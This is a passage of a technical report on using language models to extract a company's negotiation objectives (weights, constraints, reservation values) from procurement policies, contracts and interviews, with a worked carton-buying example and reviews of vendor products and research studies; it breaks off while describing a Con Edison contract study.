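# Using language models to extract a company's negotiation objectives from documents and manager interviews

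## Negotiation objectives and where a company's are recorded

In automated negotiation, a program makes, evaluates and answers offers on behalf of a person or an organisation. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1990s, and large companies have used it since the start of the 2020s to buy from small suppliers that their human buyers don't have time to call. The bargaining is fast. In a simulation in *Generative AI for Automated Negotiation* (Mohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a buying agent from the electronics company NEC exchanged 684 offers with a supplier and agreed on a delivery schedule in under a second.

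Negotiating quickly doesn't help if an agent pursues the wrong objectives, so someone first has to tell it what the company wants, how much of one thing the company would give up for another, and when to walk away. Few companies have all of this written down in one place. Some of it is in procurement policies, old contracts and bid records, and a good deal is in managers' heads. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read documents and interview people, so researchers and software vendors have begun to use them to work out a company's objectives. Most of the evidence concerns a single step of that work or a task that only resembles it.

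Each item under negotiation is an *issue*: price, say, or payment term, or delivery time. A *negotiation objective* is an explicit statement of what one party wants across the issues: its constraints, weights, trade-offs and reservation value. Most of this fits into a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible deal a number, higher for deals the party prefers. The common version, set out in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is additive:

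U(deal) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the score of the agreed value on the first issue, from 0 for the worst value in a stated range to 1 for the best. The *weight* w₁ is the share of total utility gained by moving that issue from the worst value in the range to the best. The weights add up to 1, so the worst possible deal has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.

A *trade-off rate* is how much of one issue the party would give up for a unit of another, and it can be calculated from the weights and ranges. The *reservation value* is the utility of the best alternative to a deal, and the party should reject any deal with a lower utility. People in business more often speak of a *reservation price*, the worst price a party should accept when all other terms are fixed. A *constraint* is a condition that a deal must meet whatever else it offers, so it is not included in the sum.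 For example, a food company may refuse any packaging without a safety certificate, however cheap.

### The carton example

Take a buyer of cartons who negotiates three issues, with scores that rise in a straight line from worst to best.

| Issue | Worst | Best | Weight | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per carton | €1.20 | €1.00 | 0.60 | 0.03 per cent saved |
| Payment term | 30 days | 90 days | 0.15 | 0.025 per ten extra days |
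| Delivery time | 15 days | 5 days | 0.25 | 0.025 per day sooner |

The last column is the weight divided by the length of the range. Delivery has a weight of 0.25 over ten days, or 0.025 a day. Payment has a weight of 0.15 over sixty days, or 0.0025 a day, so ten more days to pay are worth the same to this buyer as delivery one day sooner. Price has a weight of 0.60 over twenty cents, or 0.03 a cent, so about 0.83 cents off each carton is also worth 0.025. An agent with these figures can trade any of these three changes for another without loss to the buyer.

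Suppose another supplier has already offered the buyer a price of €1.14, 60 days to pay and delivery in 10 days. The price is six cents below the worst price, so it scores 0.3. The other two terms are halfway along their ranges.

0.60 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.38

That is the reservation value. The reservation price depends on the other terms. With payment after 60 days and delivery in 10, it is €1.14. If the new supplier insists on payment after 30 days, it falls to €1.115. If the supplier grants 90 days and delivers in 5, those two terms add 0.40 to the offer's value, and the buyer should accept any price in the range. A single maximum price that a manager gives an agent is therefore correct only for a particular combination of terms.

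The weights in the table are assumed to be what the company really wants, so they can be used to measure the error in an extracted set. Suppose a program read the company's files and returned 0.70 for price, 0.20 for payment and 0.10 for delivery. Someone skimming the list might not notice that a day of delivery is now valued at 0.29 cents, about a third of its worth. An agent using these weights would give up days of delivery for far too little money.

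A weight can also only be interpreted together with its range. Suppose the market softens and no supplier asks more than €1.10. The buyer's trade-off rates have not changed, but the price range is now worth only half as much as before, and after rescaling the weights become 0.43, 0.21 and 0.36. A manager's statement that "price is 60 per cent of it" is therefore incomplete without the price range.

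The additive form is simple because it assumes that the value agreed on one issue has no influence on the utility of another, an assumption that *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) makes explicit. This assumption can fail. Delivery in five days may be worth little to a buyer on its own but a lot if the supplier also accepts small orders, because the buyer can then run a smaller warehouse. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) generalises the weighted sum to issues that interact in this way, but someone then has to find more numbers.

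Mohammad and colleagues raise a different objection, that any fixed equation oversimplifies procurement preferences because they shift with production plans, forecasts and markets. They simulated a trading company that negotiates its petroleum deliveries to match expected demand. Negotiating on the assumption of constant demand cut the stock it carried by 10%, and using a forecast that also drew on news text cut it by 24%. The simulation tested forecasting and did not involve extracting objectives from company documents, but it does suggest that a correct utility function can go out of date within a season. The carton example still uses the plain sum, as most negotiating agents do.

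### What each source can hold

Procurement policies contain constraints, mixed with many procedural rules. Unimarket, a vendor of purchasing software, sells a tool that extracts from a customer's policy the routes a purchase may take, the spending thresholds, the required approvals and the definitions of purchasing categories. None of these is a weight; a rule requiring three quotes for orders above a certain sum, for example, governs how the company buys but doesn't define a good carton deal. Some companies also keep a *playbook*, a written list of preferred, fallback and unacceptable positions for each contract clause.

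A signed contract records one deal that the company accepted, but the edits between drafts can reveal more. Suppose the buyer pays €1.08 a carton after 30 days in one draft and agrees to €1.10 after 60 days in the next, with no other changes. The extra thirty days of credit were then worth at least two cents a carton to that buyer. The true figure in the example is 2.5 cents. This method only works if the parties bargained. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) reports that around 20% of Walmart's suppliers were on standard terms, which often had never been negotiated. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Purchaser-Centric, Concurrent, and Strategic Supplier Negotiations* (Stütz, Karras and colleagues, 2025) reports that purchasers at the German engineering group Bosch often accept a supplier's first offer to save effort. Such contracts reflect suppliers'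 opening prices and the purchasers' workload more than the trade-offs the company would accept.

Records of bids and awards come closest to listing trade-off rates explicitly. Kloepfel Consulting's *Negotiation Management in Purchasing* describes a practice in which the buying company converts criteria such as payment terms, quality and sustainability into money, adjusts each bid by a bonus or penalty, and compares the adjusted prices. Suppose one supplier bids €1.08 with 30 days to pay and delivery in 12 days, and another bids €1.10 with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10. The carton buyer would subtract 2.5 cents from the second bid for the longer payment term and 1.7 cents for the faster delivery, and so rank it first at an adjusted €1.058. If the company kept this calculation, the rates can be read from it. If it kept only the bids and the winner's name, the award still implies that the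 second package was worth more to it than the first, but not by how much. The records of losing bids are also useful, because the best of them is often the alternative that sets the reservation value.

Managers remember things that no document records, such as why a more expensive bidder won, whether last month's alternative offer still stands, and which delay once stopped a production line. When managers say what they want or would choose, they give a *stated preference*. A contract award is a *revealed preference*, which is what a person's actual choices imply they want. The two can disagree, and neither is always the better guide, because a manager may misremember and an award may have been a mistake. Testing the extracted objectives requires a *held-out choice*, a real or test decision that is kept out of the extraction and used only to check its result.

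### Writing the function by hand

The older way to obtain a utility function is to question the person who has the preferences. According to Mohammad and colleagues, most of this research uses standard gambles, which are choices between a sure result and a lottery. For the carton buyer, the sure result could be the best price (€1.00) with the worst of everything else (30 days to pay and delivery in 15 days). The lottery yields the best possible deal with probability p and the worst possible deal otherwise. The buyer gambles at p = 0.9, takes the sure deal at p = 0.2, and is indifferent at some probability in between. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the probability at which the buyer is indifferent equals the utility of the sure deal. Here it is 0.60, which is also the weight of price. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone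 whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions.

Finding the number takes several questions. If each answer halves the remaining interval, five questions narrow the weight of price to a range about 0.03 wide. Five more do the same for payment, and the remaining weight goes to delivery. Ten questions would be manageable, but they cover only three issues with straight-line scores. A real buyer's score for delivery may drop steeply on the day the packing line runs out of cartons, and individual values then need their own questions. With price in steps of one cent, payment in steps of ten days and delivery in steps of one day, the example contains 21 prices, 7 payment terms and 11 delivery times, or 1,617 possible deals. The additive form reduces these to 39 scores and three weights. A company with hundreds of purchasing categories would have to repeat the exercise for many of them,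 and again when conditions change.

The questions are also unfamiliar to purchasing managers, because suppliers don't offer them lotteries. Mohammad and colleagues call the questions difficult to understand and a poor way for users to express what they know. Part of the problem may be that people do not necessarily use an explicit utility function. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) acknowledges this, although the agents it presents depend on one.

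Researchers have tried to reduce the effort people spend on stating their preferences. Negoisst, a negotiation support system described in the University of Hohenheim's *Research project Negoisst*, estimates the utility of offers with a hybrid conjoint method, in which people rate single issues and some whole packages and the system estimates the rest statistically. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding describe an agent that weighs the user's effort when deciding, at each stage of the bargaining, how much more to ask. The problem remained in 2017, when Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues made accurate representation of the user one of three themes in their survey of what the field still needed, *When will negotiation agents be able to represent us?*

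With an LLM, a manager could explain the company's objectives in ordinary words instead of using the lotteries. Mohammad and colleagues propose this use but do not test it. Much research on LLMs as negotiators skips the step of eliciting objectives. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of how well LLMs bargain over a house, the prompt gives the buyer a target price of $225,000 and a ceiling of $235,000. Such results can show how well a model pursues an objective, but not whether it could have identified one.

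### Current commercial practice

Companies that deploy negotiating agents have to specify their objectives, and for most of the short history of these products people have done this work. The best-documented vendor is Pactum, whose software has negotiated for Walmart since 2021. The discussion below relies largely on accounts by vendors, customers and the press. These accounts describe how a company's objectives get into the system, but none includes a test of whether the objectives were right.

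Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, described how Pactum originally learned a client's objectives. Its human negotiation experts interviewed the client about the terms it wanted on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, the trade-offs it would make among them, and its red lines. In this report's terms, the client supplied ranges, trade-off rates and constraints.

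*Chatbot Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes Walmart's first trial, a three-month pilot in Canada in which the chatbot approached 89 suppliers of goods such as shopping carts. Walmart wanted better payment schedules and was ready to make concessions on its standard right to terminate a contract. It also let the chatbot offer suppliers growth opportunities in return for discounts. Walmart's buyers supplied scenarios, from which the system built its scripts. The chatbot closed deals with 64% of the suppliers at an average saving of 1.5%. By late 2022, after Walmart had extended it to three more countries, these had risen to 68% and 3%. Both percentages measure what the chatbot obtained on terms that someone had already chosen, so they cannot show whether the termination clause was worth more to Walmart than the extra days of credit. Other accounts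 agree that Walmart supplied the instructions. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* mentions precise programmed boundaries on what the buyer will concede, and CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* says Walmart specifies its budgets and needs before the software contacts anyone.

*The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*, by Pactum's co-founder Korjus, describes two concepts that closely match the definitions above. The "Contract Space" is the set of negotiable terms, and the "Value Function" records how much value each term and trade-off creates for the client. Pactum uses rule-based software to calculate offers from both, because that software's decisions can be explained. It uses LLMs for other tasks, such as filling in supplier profiles, spotting opportunities to negotiate and personalising messages. The system sets its opening prices and limits using historical parameters,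 and lowers its opening price on freight routes where suppliers readily accept. Korjus writes that the client's value function "is mapped" for the software, but doesn't say who maps it or from what.

By 2026 such systems were in wide use. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that run AI negotiators at scale and with binding terms, and Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* still lists Walmart as a customer. The division of labour between people and software has changed less than the scale of use. In *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026), Pactum assures buyers that their own team defines the price thresholds, term ranges, category policies and strategies before any conversation with a supplier begins.

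A newer product, Pactum's *Alignment Agent*, does move towards extraction. Launched in March 2026, it reads a client's policy documents and category strategies, proposes the rules it finds in them and asks about the ones that nobody wrote down. The client's staff edit the rules and decide when each takes effect. Until then, a rule runs silently beside the human reviewers, and the client compares its results with their decisions, including on past requests they had already judged. Pactum reports 99% agreement with one customer's reviewers before the agent acted alone. The product puts the whole pattern of reading, asking and checking into commercial use, but the 99% concerns purchase requests, which pass or fail on constraints such as whether the supplier is approved and whether the payment term matches the contract. Agreement on these constraints doesn't measure how much a client values a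 better term, for example whether ten more days to pay are worth 0.83 cents or three.

The negotiating agents follow the same rulebook and also need a rate for trading one term against another. In an example on Pactum's product page, a supplier asks for $10,400 with payment after 45 days, and the agent responds with three offers that trade price against payment terms. To choose those offers sensibly, the agent must already have a rate for converting days into dollars. Pactum says every trade stays within limits the client has set, but those limits don't supply the rate.

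Some of a company's objectives may not appear among the contract terms. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators, in which people played suppliers negotiating with a buyer built on ChatGPT. The buyer got larger discounts and better payment terms, and reached agreement faster, with a competitive prompt, but a collaborative prompt left suppliers more trusting, more satisfied and more willing to deal again. A utility function that included only price and payment terms would rank the competitive buyer higher. To find out whether the company would agree, someone would have to ask how much it values its relationship with the supplier.

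### Negotia

Negotia, a research prototype that Stütz and colleagues built with Bosch, uses an LLM throughout but still needs a lot of input from the purchaser. It writes emails and contracts for negotiations with several suppliers at once. Before it drafts anything, the purchaser has to select the suppliers, define the targets and choose fitting strategies. To select suppliers, purchasers can filter a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about Bosch's suppliers. They can choose strategies from a shared collection written by procurement experts, which includes creating a win-win scenario and stalling to gather further offers. The targets and chosen strategies then go into the context of GPT-4, which writes the drafts.

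The purchaser supplies the targets. Negotia stores them and passes them on, and no step in its published workflow derives them from Bosch's policies or contracts. The evaluation did not test whether the targets were right. Stütz and colleagues report that users gave the system 88.75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and that experts rated the drafts for qualities such as correctness, completeness and credibility. A draft can score well on all of these even if its targets are wrong. Bosch experts also estimated that saving 3% on €2.4 billion of minor purchases would come to €72 million a year, but this figure leaves out any concessions on payment terms or delivery time made to get those savings.

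## Reading procurement policies

A procurement policy is a convenient starting point because the company has already written it down and expects its buyers to follow it. A model extracting negotiation objectives from a policy has to split the document into passages and find those relevant to a deal. It then has to label what each passage does, quote the exact words that support each label, and sort out exceptions and outdated versions. The evidence on these steps comes from related tasks, such as checking loan applications against a bank's lending policy. None of the studies below examined how much of one term a buyer would give up for another.

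Suppose the carton buyer's company has the following policy, invented for this example.

> 1. This policy takes effect on 1 March 2026 and replaces the 2023 packaging guide.
> 2. Packaging that touches food must have a valid safety certificate.
> 3. Orders above €25,000 need three quotes and the signature of the head of purchasing.
> 4. Suppliers must accept payment after 30 days or more and deliver within 15 days. The delivery limit does not apply to seasonal cartons ordered two months ahead.
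> 5. Buyers should seek the lowest price. When prices are close, they should prefer faster delivery to a longer payment term.
> 6. We want to treat our suppliers fairly and reduce packaging waste.

The old guide, which sets a minimum payment term of 45 days, is still on the company's intranet.

### From document to rules

The carton policy's six paragraphs hardly need splitting, but real policies are longer. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to split privacy rules and AI governance documents before an LLM turned them into machine-readable rules. Whole paragraphs worked best. Overlapping windows of sentences led the model to write similar rules more than once, and single sentences lost the qualifiers around them. For example, a model that saw only the first sentence of paragraph 4 of the carton policy would apply the 15-day limit to seasonal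 cartons too.

Most paragraphs of a long policy have nothing to do with the terms of a deal. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank that gives Claude Opus 4.8 the 90 paragraphs of a 50-page lending policy one at a time. The model decides whether each paragraph contains a concrete requirement for the content of a loan application. If it does, the model looks for the relevant information in a sample application and drops the paragraph if there is none. A version for purchasing would look for requirements on the terms of a deal and use a sample contract instead of a sample application.

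Voboril ran the extraction five times. Each run produced between 34 and 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared every time. Consistency alone is weak evidence of completeness, since a model can miss the same paragraph in every run, but all five runs also included the 16 rules an expert had marked as critical.

Finding the right passage seems easier than stating what it requires. In one of Datla and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5-mini, with a further step to repair faulty rules, scored 0.98 out of 1 at finding the passages where human annotators had identified a rule. Its descriptions of what those passages required scored 0.56 for similarity to the annotators' descriptions, and its descriptions of the attached conditions scored 0.43. An LLM judged the similarity and may have penalised some harmless rewording, but the gap is large.

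A test on a real playbook had a similar result. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) applied 95 guidelines from a company's playbook for confidentiality agreements to five contracts, which gave 475 decisions for the company's legal team to verify. Passing every clause would have been right 86.5% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. On a score from 0 to 100 that counts both missed violations and false alarms, GPT-4.1 got 42 with the guidelines and the contract in its prompt. It raised far too many false alarms, and showing it only the most relevant paragraphs of the contract made no difference.

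PolicyGuard got 74 with the same model. The LLM rewrites each guideline as an explicit condition and answers narrow true-or-false questions about the contract, and a logic program then makes the final decision. Even without the logic program, adding the rewritten guideline to the original raised accuracy from 76% to 84%, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what a vague guideline requires. The result comes from one company and one type of contract, and the rules are all pass-or-fail.

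The next step is to attach the source. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a system at the German central bank that stores each extracted value in a standard form, in the document's own words, and within an exact quotation. For the carton buyer's payment term, the entry would hold "at least 30 days", the policy's own phrase, and the whole first sentence of paragraph 4. A simple program can then search the policy for the quotation and reject the entry if it isn't there. This catches an invented rule but not a genuine sentence with the wrong label, so a person still has to check the labels.

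The record needs a separate field for exceptions. Voboril's rules have one field for when a rule applies and another for when it is suspended, and the model can look up the Austrian bank's annex of 16 defined exceptions. Voboril manually replaced the text of three paragraphs where the bank departs from its parent group's policy. In a later test on 11 real loan applications, the system flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank already knew about. It missed one because the application also listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to.

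Old versions cause a similar confusion. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an operating procedure still gives a threshold of $50,000, although a later policy has cut it to $25,000 for professional services. The agent notices that the procedure is older than the change and searches for the current policy. The carton policy is easier because paragraph 1 says what it replaces. A model that read only the 2023 guide would reject every supplier that wants payment after 30 days, including the one that bid €1.08 in the earlier example. Where no document says which one prevails, the later date is only a hint, because a recent guide for one site may not override an older policy for the whole group.

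### Constraints and an order of priorities

With the 2023 guide out of the way, the carton policy comes down to this:

| Paragraph | Label | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Constraint | Refuse food packaging without a valid certificate |
| 3 | Approval threshold | Above €25,000, get three quotes and a signature |
| 4 | Constraint | Payment after at least 30 days; delivery within 15 days, except for some seasonal cartons |
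| 5 | Preference | Price first, then delivery, then payment term |
| 6 | Aspiration | Nothing that a single deal can pass or fail |

The labels depend on what a sentence does, and its verb can be misleading. Paragraph 3 is as strict as paragraph 2, but an agent needs it only to know when to stop for a signature. Paragraph 6 might matter a great deal to the company, but it doesn't set a limit. A manager could perhaps turn it into one, such as a limit on plastic coating.

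The two limits in paragraph 4 are also the worst ends of the buyer's ranges for payment and delivery. The best ends, the whole price range and the reservation value have to come from other sources. The reservation value depends partly on recent offers from other suppliers, which a policy doesn't include.

That leaves the weights. Suppose we read paragraph 5 as a ranking of the three weights over the ranges in the carton example. The buyer's true weights of 0.60 for price, 0.25 for delivery and 0.15 for payment fit the ranking. So do 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and so do 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Delivery one day sooner is worth a tenth of the delivery weight, and a cent off the price is worth a twentieth of the price weight. A day is therefore worth

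2 × (delivery weight ÷ price weight) cents.

This comes to 0.83 cents with the true weights, 1.75 with the second set and 0.13 with the third. From the ranking, we can infer only that a day is worth less than two cents.

The difference is enough to change the winner, even though the true weights and the third set both obey the policy. In the earlier example, the first bid was €1.08 with 30 days to pay and delivery in 12 days, and the second was €1.10 with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10. The second bid won with the true weights. With the third set, it loses 0.09 of utility on price and gains only 0.032 on the other two issues, so the first bid wins.

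Paragraph 5 may set a threshold rather than rank weights. It says that delivery counts "where prices are close", which could mean that the buyer should ignore delivery unless the prices are within some margin, which the policy doesn't give. If the margin is one cent, the cheaper of the two bids wins at once, but if it is three cents, delivery decides and the other bid wins.

### Asking the model for the missing numbers

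A model will often supply a number if someone asks for one. In *Data-Driven Automated Reporting Solution for External Collaborations*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Juul and Lorentzon (2026) describe work at the drug company AstraZeneca. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, extract the objectives of research partnerships from contracts and then turn them into key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measures of whether a project is going well. These objectives, such as developing a certain kind of model, aren't negotiation objectives, and they come from contracts instead of policies, but reading a policy involves much the same two steps of copying out the stated aims and then making them measurable.

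The data were 15 academic and 3 business contracts from AstraZeneca, and 7 public agreements on natural resources. The two students marked the objectives themselves, and said they were neither legal nor pharmaceutical experts. GPT-4o was prompted to quote the objectives word for word. A program then paired each extracted objective with the most similar one on the students' list and measured how closely their wording matched.

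The thesis reports highs of around 85%, but these averages include only paired objectives. In the academic contracts, 87% of the words in an extracted objective also appeared in its partner, and 83% of the partner's words appeared in the extraction. If the students marked six objectives and the model returned those six word for word, along with four others, the score would be 100%. Juul and Lorentzon also calculated a stricter average that gives every unpaired objective a zero, which would be 60% in this example. On the academic contracts, the stricter averages were 57% and 55%.

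Most of the unmatched objectives were extra ones from the model, some of which may have been good ones that the students had missed. But the model produced more extra objectives when the students fed it three long business contracts in segments instead of choosing the relevant excerpts, and the stricter score, which combines both percentages, fell from 55% to 29%. This happened even though the prompt told the model to return nothing if a text contained no objective. A model that reads a policy paragraph by paragraph runs the same risk, which is a good reason to have a separate filter like Voboril's.

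The conversion to KPIs went worse. Seven people who worked on the partnerships judged 101 KPIs from eight of the academic contracts. On average, they found 41% relevant, 38% clear, 33% actionable and 49% measurable, while 39% met none of these criteria. One person answered for two projects and rejected nearly every KPI. Without those two surveys, the share that met none of the criteria falls from 39% to 21%.

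The KPIs that GPT-4o derived from a contract's own objectives did worse than some from a general list, which the students had compiled by interviewing AstraZeneca staff. Only 30% of the contract-specific KPIs were relevant, compared with 88% of the general ones about keeping to the budget. Many of the contract-specific KPIs were just counts, such as the number of models developed for an aim to develop models. One respondent objected that three sheds and a palace would count as four houses. GPT-4o also added a 12-month period for scientific publications without any clear reason.

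A newer model would probably copy the objectives more accurately and write better KPIs, but it still couldn't extract a number that the document doesn't contain. If it turned paragraph 5 of the carton policy into a delivery weight of 0.30, that figure would be a guess, even though it would look reasonable.

### What automatic checks can establish

Guesses of this kind can be hard to spot, as a project on Swiss public purchasing shows. Swiss law requires public buyers to include sustainability criteria in their tenders. *Generating and Evaluating Sustainable Procurement Criteria for the Swiss Public Sector* (Gao, Matoshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives official Swiss and EU guidelines to an OpenAI model, which returns a table of criteria for a sector such as furniture or printing, each with three levels of ambition. In one table, the levels for wood are 70%, 90% and 100%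 certified material. This is close to extracting constraints from a policy, and the output has the same limit: the tables don't weight the criteria against price or each other.

Gao and colleagues compared the tables with ones that an expert had compiled by hand. They measured coverage by dividing the number of rows in the model's table by the number in the expert's. The model o4-mini scored a perfect 1.0 for communication devices because it wrote as many rows as the expert, but this measure does not check whether the rows cover the right topics. A second measure pairs rows by topic and compares their wording. Scores for the criteria were mostly around 0.65, whatever the model or sector. This measure detects rows on the wrong subject, but it would probably rate two sentences as almost identical if they differed only in a percentage, or in 30 days against 45.

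The third check uses another LLM, GPT-5-mini, as a judge. It reads one row at a time and gives scores from 1 to 5 for technical correctness, completeness, the spacing of the ambition levels and the language. The judge can identify a vague or badly written criterion, but it can't check whether a well-written threshold appears in the guideline, because the prompt doesn't include the guideline.

People found problems that these scores did not show. Two data scientists compared 50 generated furniture criteria with the expert's 60 and found no counterpart for 8 of the 60. The generated criteria were also less than a third as long on average and often left out the specific certificates a bidder would need. A procurement expert who tried the tool complained that it paraphrased where the exact wording mattered, omitted criteria and sometimes made up thresholds. Gao and colleagues now want a strict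 mode that copies the source word for word and identifies where each passage came from, which would make invented thresholds easy to spot.

### What written rules leave unsaid

Even a perfect reading of the policy might not give an agent what an experienced buyer knows. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that organisations write down what to do in the normal case but leave out where the rule stops working, the value of a fact that the current case depends on, who has to find out that value, and what the organisation learned when the rule went wrong, which often survives only as another prohibition. They draw on a long line of workplace research, including Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians, who diagnosed faults with the help of stories that weren't in the official manuals. Managers may also depart from a policy they know well, which makes it harder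 to say whose objectives an agent should follow.

Li and Zhao propose to record this knowledge under five headings: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. Their main example is about customer service, but the method also fits the carton policy. OPEN gives a judgement that could be wrong, such as "for food cartons, faster delivery matters more than a longer payment term." IS gives a condition under which the judgement holds, such as when the packing line is running low on cartons. BUT must describe a real failure, such as a time when the buyer paid extra for five-day delivery and the cartons had to go into rented storage because the warehouse was full.

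The analyst then looks for the one thing that changed between the two cases, here the free space in the warehouse. Before the next purchase, the company must therefore find out how much space there will be on the delivery date. Li and Zhao call this a suspension, meaning that the agent knows which fact it needs but not yet its value. It can look the fact up or ask whoever knows. ACTION is what the company then does. RESULT may confirm the rule, move a threshold or reveal something nobody had considered. The carton buyer's utility function needs more than a single weight for delivery, since the value of speed depends on storage.

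The paper gives a small logical proof, confirmed by a short program, but reports no test on real rules or decisions. The proof shows that a system that records only whether the written condition holds can't distinguish a case where the rule is known to fail from one where a fact is missing, although the first calls for a different action and the second for a question. Li and Zhao leave open several hypotheses, including whether the extra headings would lead to better decisions, and suggest comparing the original rules with expanded ones on held-out cases. They also warn that employees may stop reporting failures if the record can be traced to them, which would make the rules seem complete when they aren't.

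A procurement policy may not need to be complete if the model can identify its gaps and prompt someone to fill them. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people who negotiate access to conflict zones. One benefit that came up was that an LLM could point out missing information while analysing a case.

There is good evidence that models can avoid filling gaps in their source material. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two models on questions that their reference material only partly covered. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and a small Llama model did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. A small drawback was that the Llama model also withheld answers on 7% of the parts that the material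 did cover.

Models can also spot unclear instructions when asked to. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test in which four models looked for ambiguities planted in business tasks. They were nearly perfect at finding contradictions and loose definitions, which would include the word "close" in paragraph 5, but weaker at noticing missing context. However, the models had been told that each task contained exactly three ambiguities. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask about it unprompted, and ask even less when they are given documents. A model reading a policy is always given documents, so its instructions would have to tell it to ask about ambiguities.

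This reply to Li and Zhao works well for the weights. The utility function has a fixed set of values to fill in, and after reading the carton policy a model can list the ones it couldn't find: the three weights, the price range, the best payment term and delivery time, and the reservation value. A manager can then be asked for each one. The full warehouse is different, because nothing in the policy hints at it and the utility function has no place for it. It will come up only if someone remembers it, perhaps when an interviewer asks about a purchase that went wrong.

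## Reading past contracts and their edits

A procurement policy sets out what a company's buyers should ask for, and the signed contracts record what they got. The carton policy sets a minimum payment term of 30 days, but it doesn't cover how often suppliers agree to 60 or which terms the buyers give up first when a supplier pushes back. A model can count such things by reading the contracts. It is harder to infer from the counts what the company wanted, because suppliers helped shape every term and some wording was included without anyone thinking about it.

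The most direct evidence is a study of one American company's contract edits. The rest comes from a legal services firm's description of its own projects and from research on how contracts get their wording. Much of that research covers merger contracts, which are longer than contracts for buying cartons and involve more expensive lawyers.

### Building a playbook from signed contracts

A playbook includes a company's positions on each clause and guidance on when to refer a question to someone more senior, according to Pitt in *How Gen AI Advances Legal Playbooks*. A company without one can draft it from its signed contracts and the template its buyers send out.

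The first step is to match each contract's clauses to the template's, which is hard because a supplier may split a clause in two or move it under another heading. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, describes a method that Narendra and colleagues published in 2024. An LLM breaks each template clause into separate ideas and decides whether the contract contains each one. It then checks the contract's ideas against the template to find anything the contract adds. If the carton template sets payment at 60 days after a correct invoice arrives and a contract sets it at 60 days after delivery, comparing only the numbers would miss the different starting date.

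Next, the model groups different wordings of the same term, so that "net 45" and "within forty-five days of invoice" become one position. It then counts the signed contracts that contain each position. In an invented example, twenty carton contracts are all based on a template that allows 60 days to pay.

| Payment term | Contracts | Position suggested by the count |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 4 | Preferred |
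| 45 days | 12 | Fallback |
| 30 days | 3 | Last resort |
| 14 days | 1 | Unacceptable, or a rare exception |

Epiq's *Reimagine Contract Playbooks With Generative AI* describes two projects of this kind, which used around twenty signed contracts for each contract type. Epiq estimates that a playbook normally takes a senior lawyer 160 hours, which would cost $48,000 to $80,000 at outside rates. With AI, less expensive staff whom Epiq calls legal engineers produce a first draft in 50% to 75% of the usual time. The firm gives no figures for the quality of the drafts.

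It does report that a tool asked for exact fallback wording may summarise or slightly alter it, and that the same prompts can give inconsistent results for different types of contract. An automatic search for the quoted wording, as with policies, would catch the alterations. A more serious problem is that neither the AI nor outside consultants can tell from a signed contract whether a departure from the template is a fallback the company would accept from anyone or an exception someone approved for one deal. The client has to explain which it was. In the carton example, the 14-day contract is probably an exception, because it breaks the policy.

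The count can also mislead because the 2023 packaging guide, which set a minimum of 45 days, was in force when the company signed most of these contracts. The peak at 45 may only show where buyers had to stop. An agent that treated 45 days as its limit would bring back a rule the company has dropped. Epiq also suggests that where a preferred position rarely survives negotiation, the company could put the fallback into its template to reduce bargaining. This might hurt the carton buyer, because suppliers who now bargain 60 days down to 45 might then bargain 45 down to 30.

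Twenty contracts is also a very small sample. If they were drawn at random from a much larger set, a term that appears in three of them could appear in between about 3% and 38% of the larger set. A term that appears in none of them could still appear in as many as one in seven. A position's absence from the file is therefore weak evidence that it is unacceptable. Setting contracts aside as held-out choices makes the sample even smaller.

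### The Con Edison study

In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) trained a system to recognise contract changes that Con Edison, a New York utility, would reject. The researchers came from Con Edison and New York University.

The researchers had little labelled data. Con Edison supplied 24 curated examples, with six acceptable and six unacceptable revisions for each of two provisions. It also supplied 20 negotiated contracts with tracked edits, ten for services and ten for equipment. Nobody had marked the changes in these contracts as good or bad, so the researchers used a simple rule. They labelled a provision unacceptable if the negotiators had edited it, and acceptable if it differed from Con Edison's template but nobody had edited it. Together, the data contained 287 acceptable and 143 unacceptable revisions.

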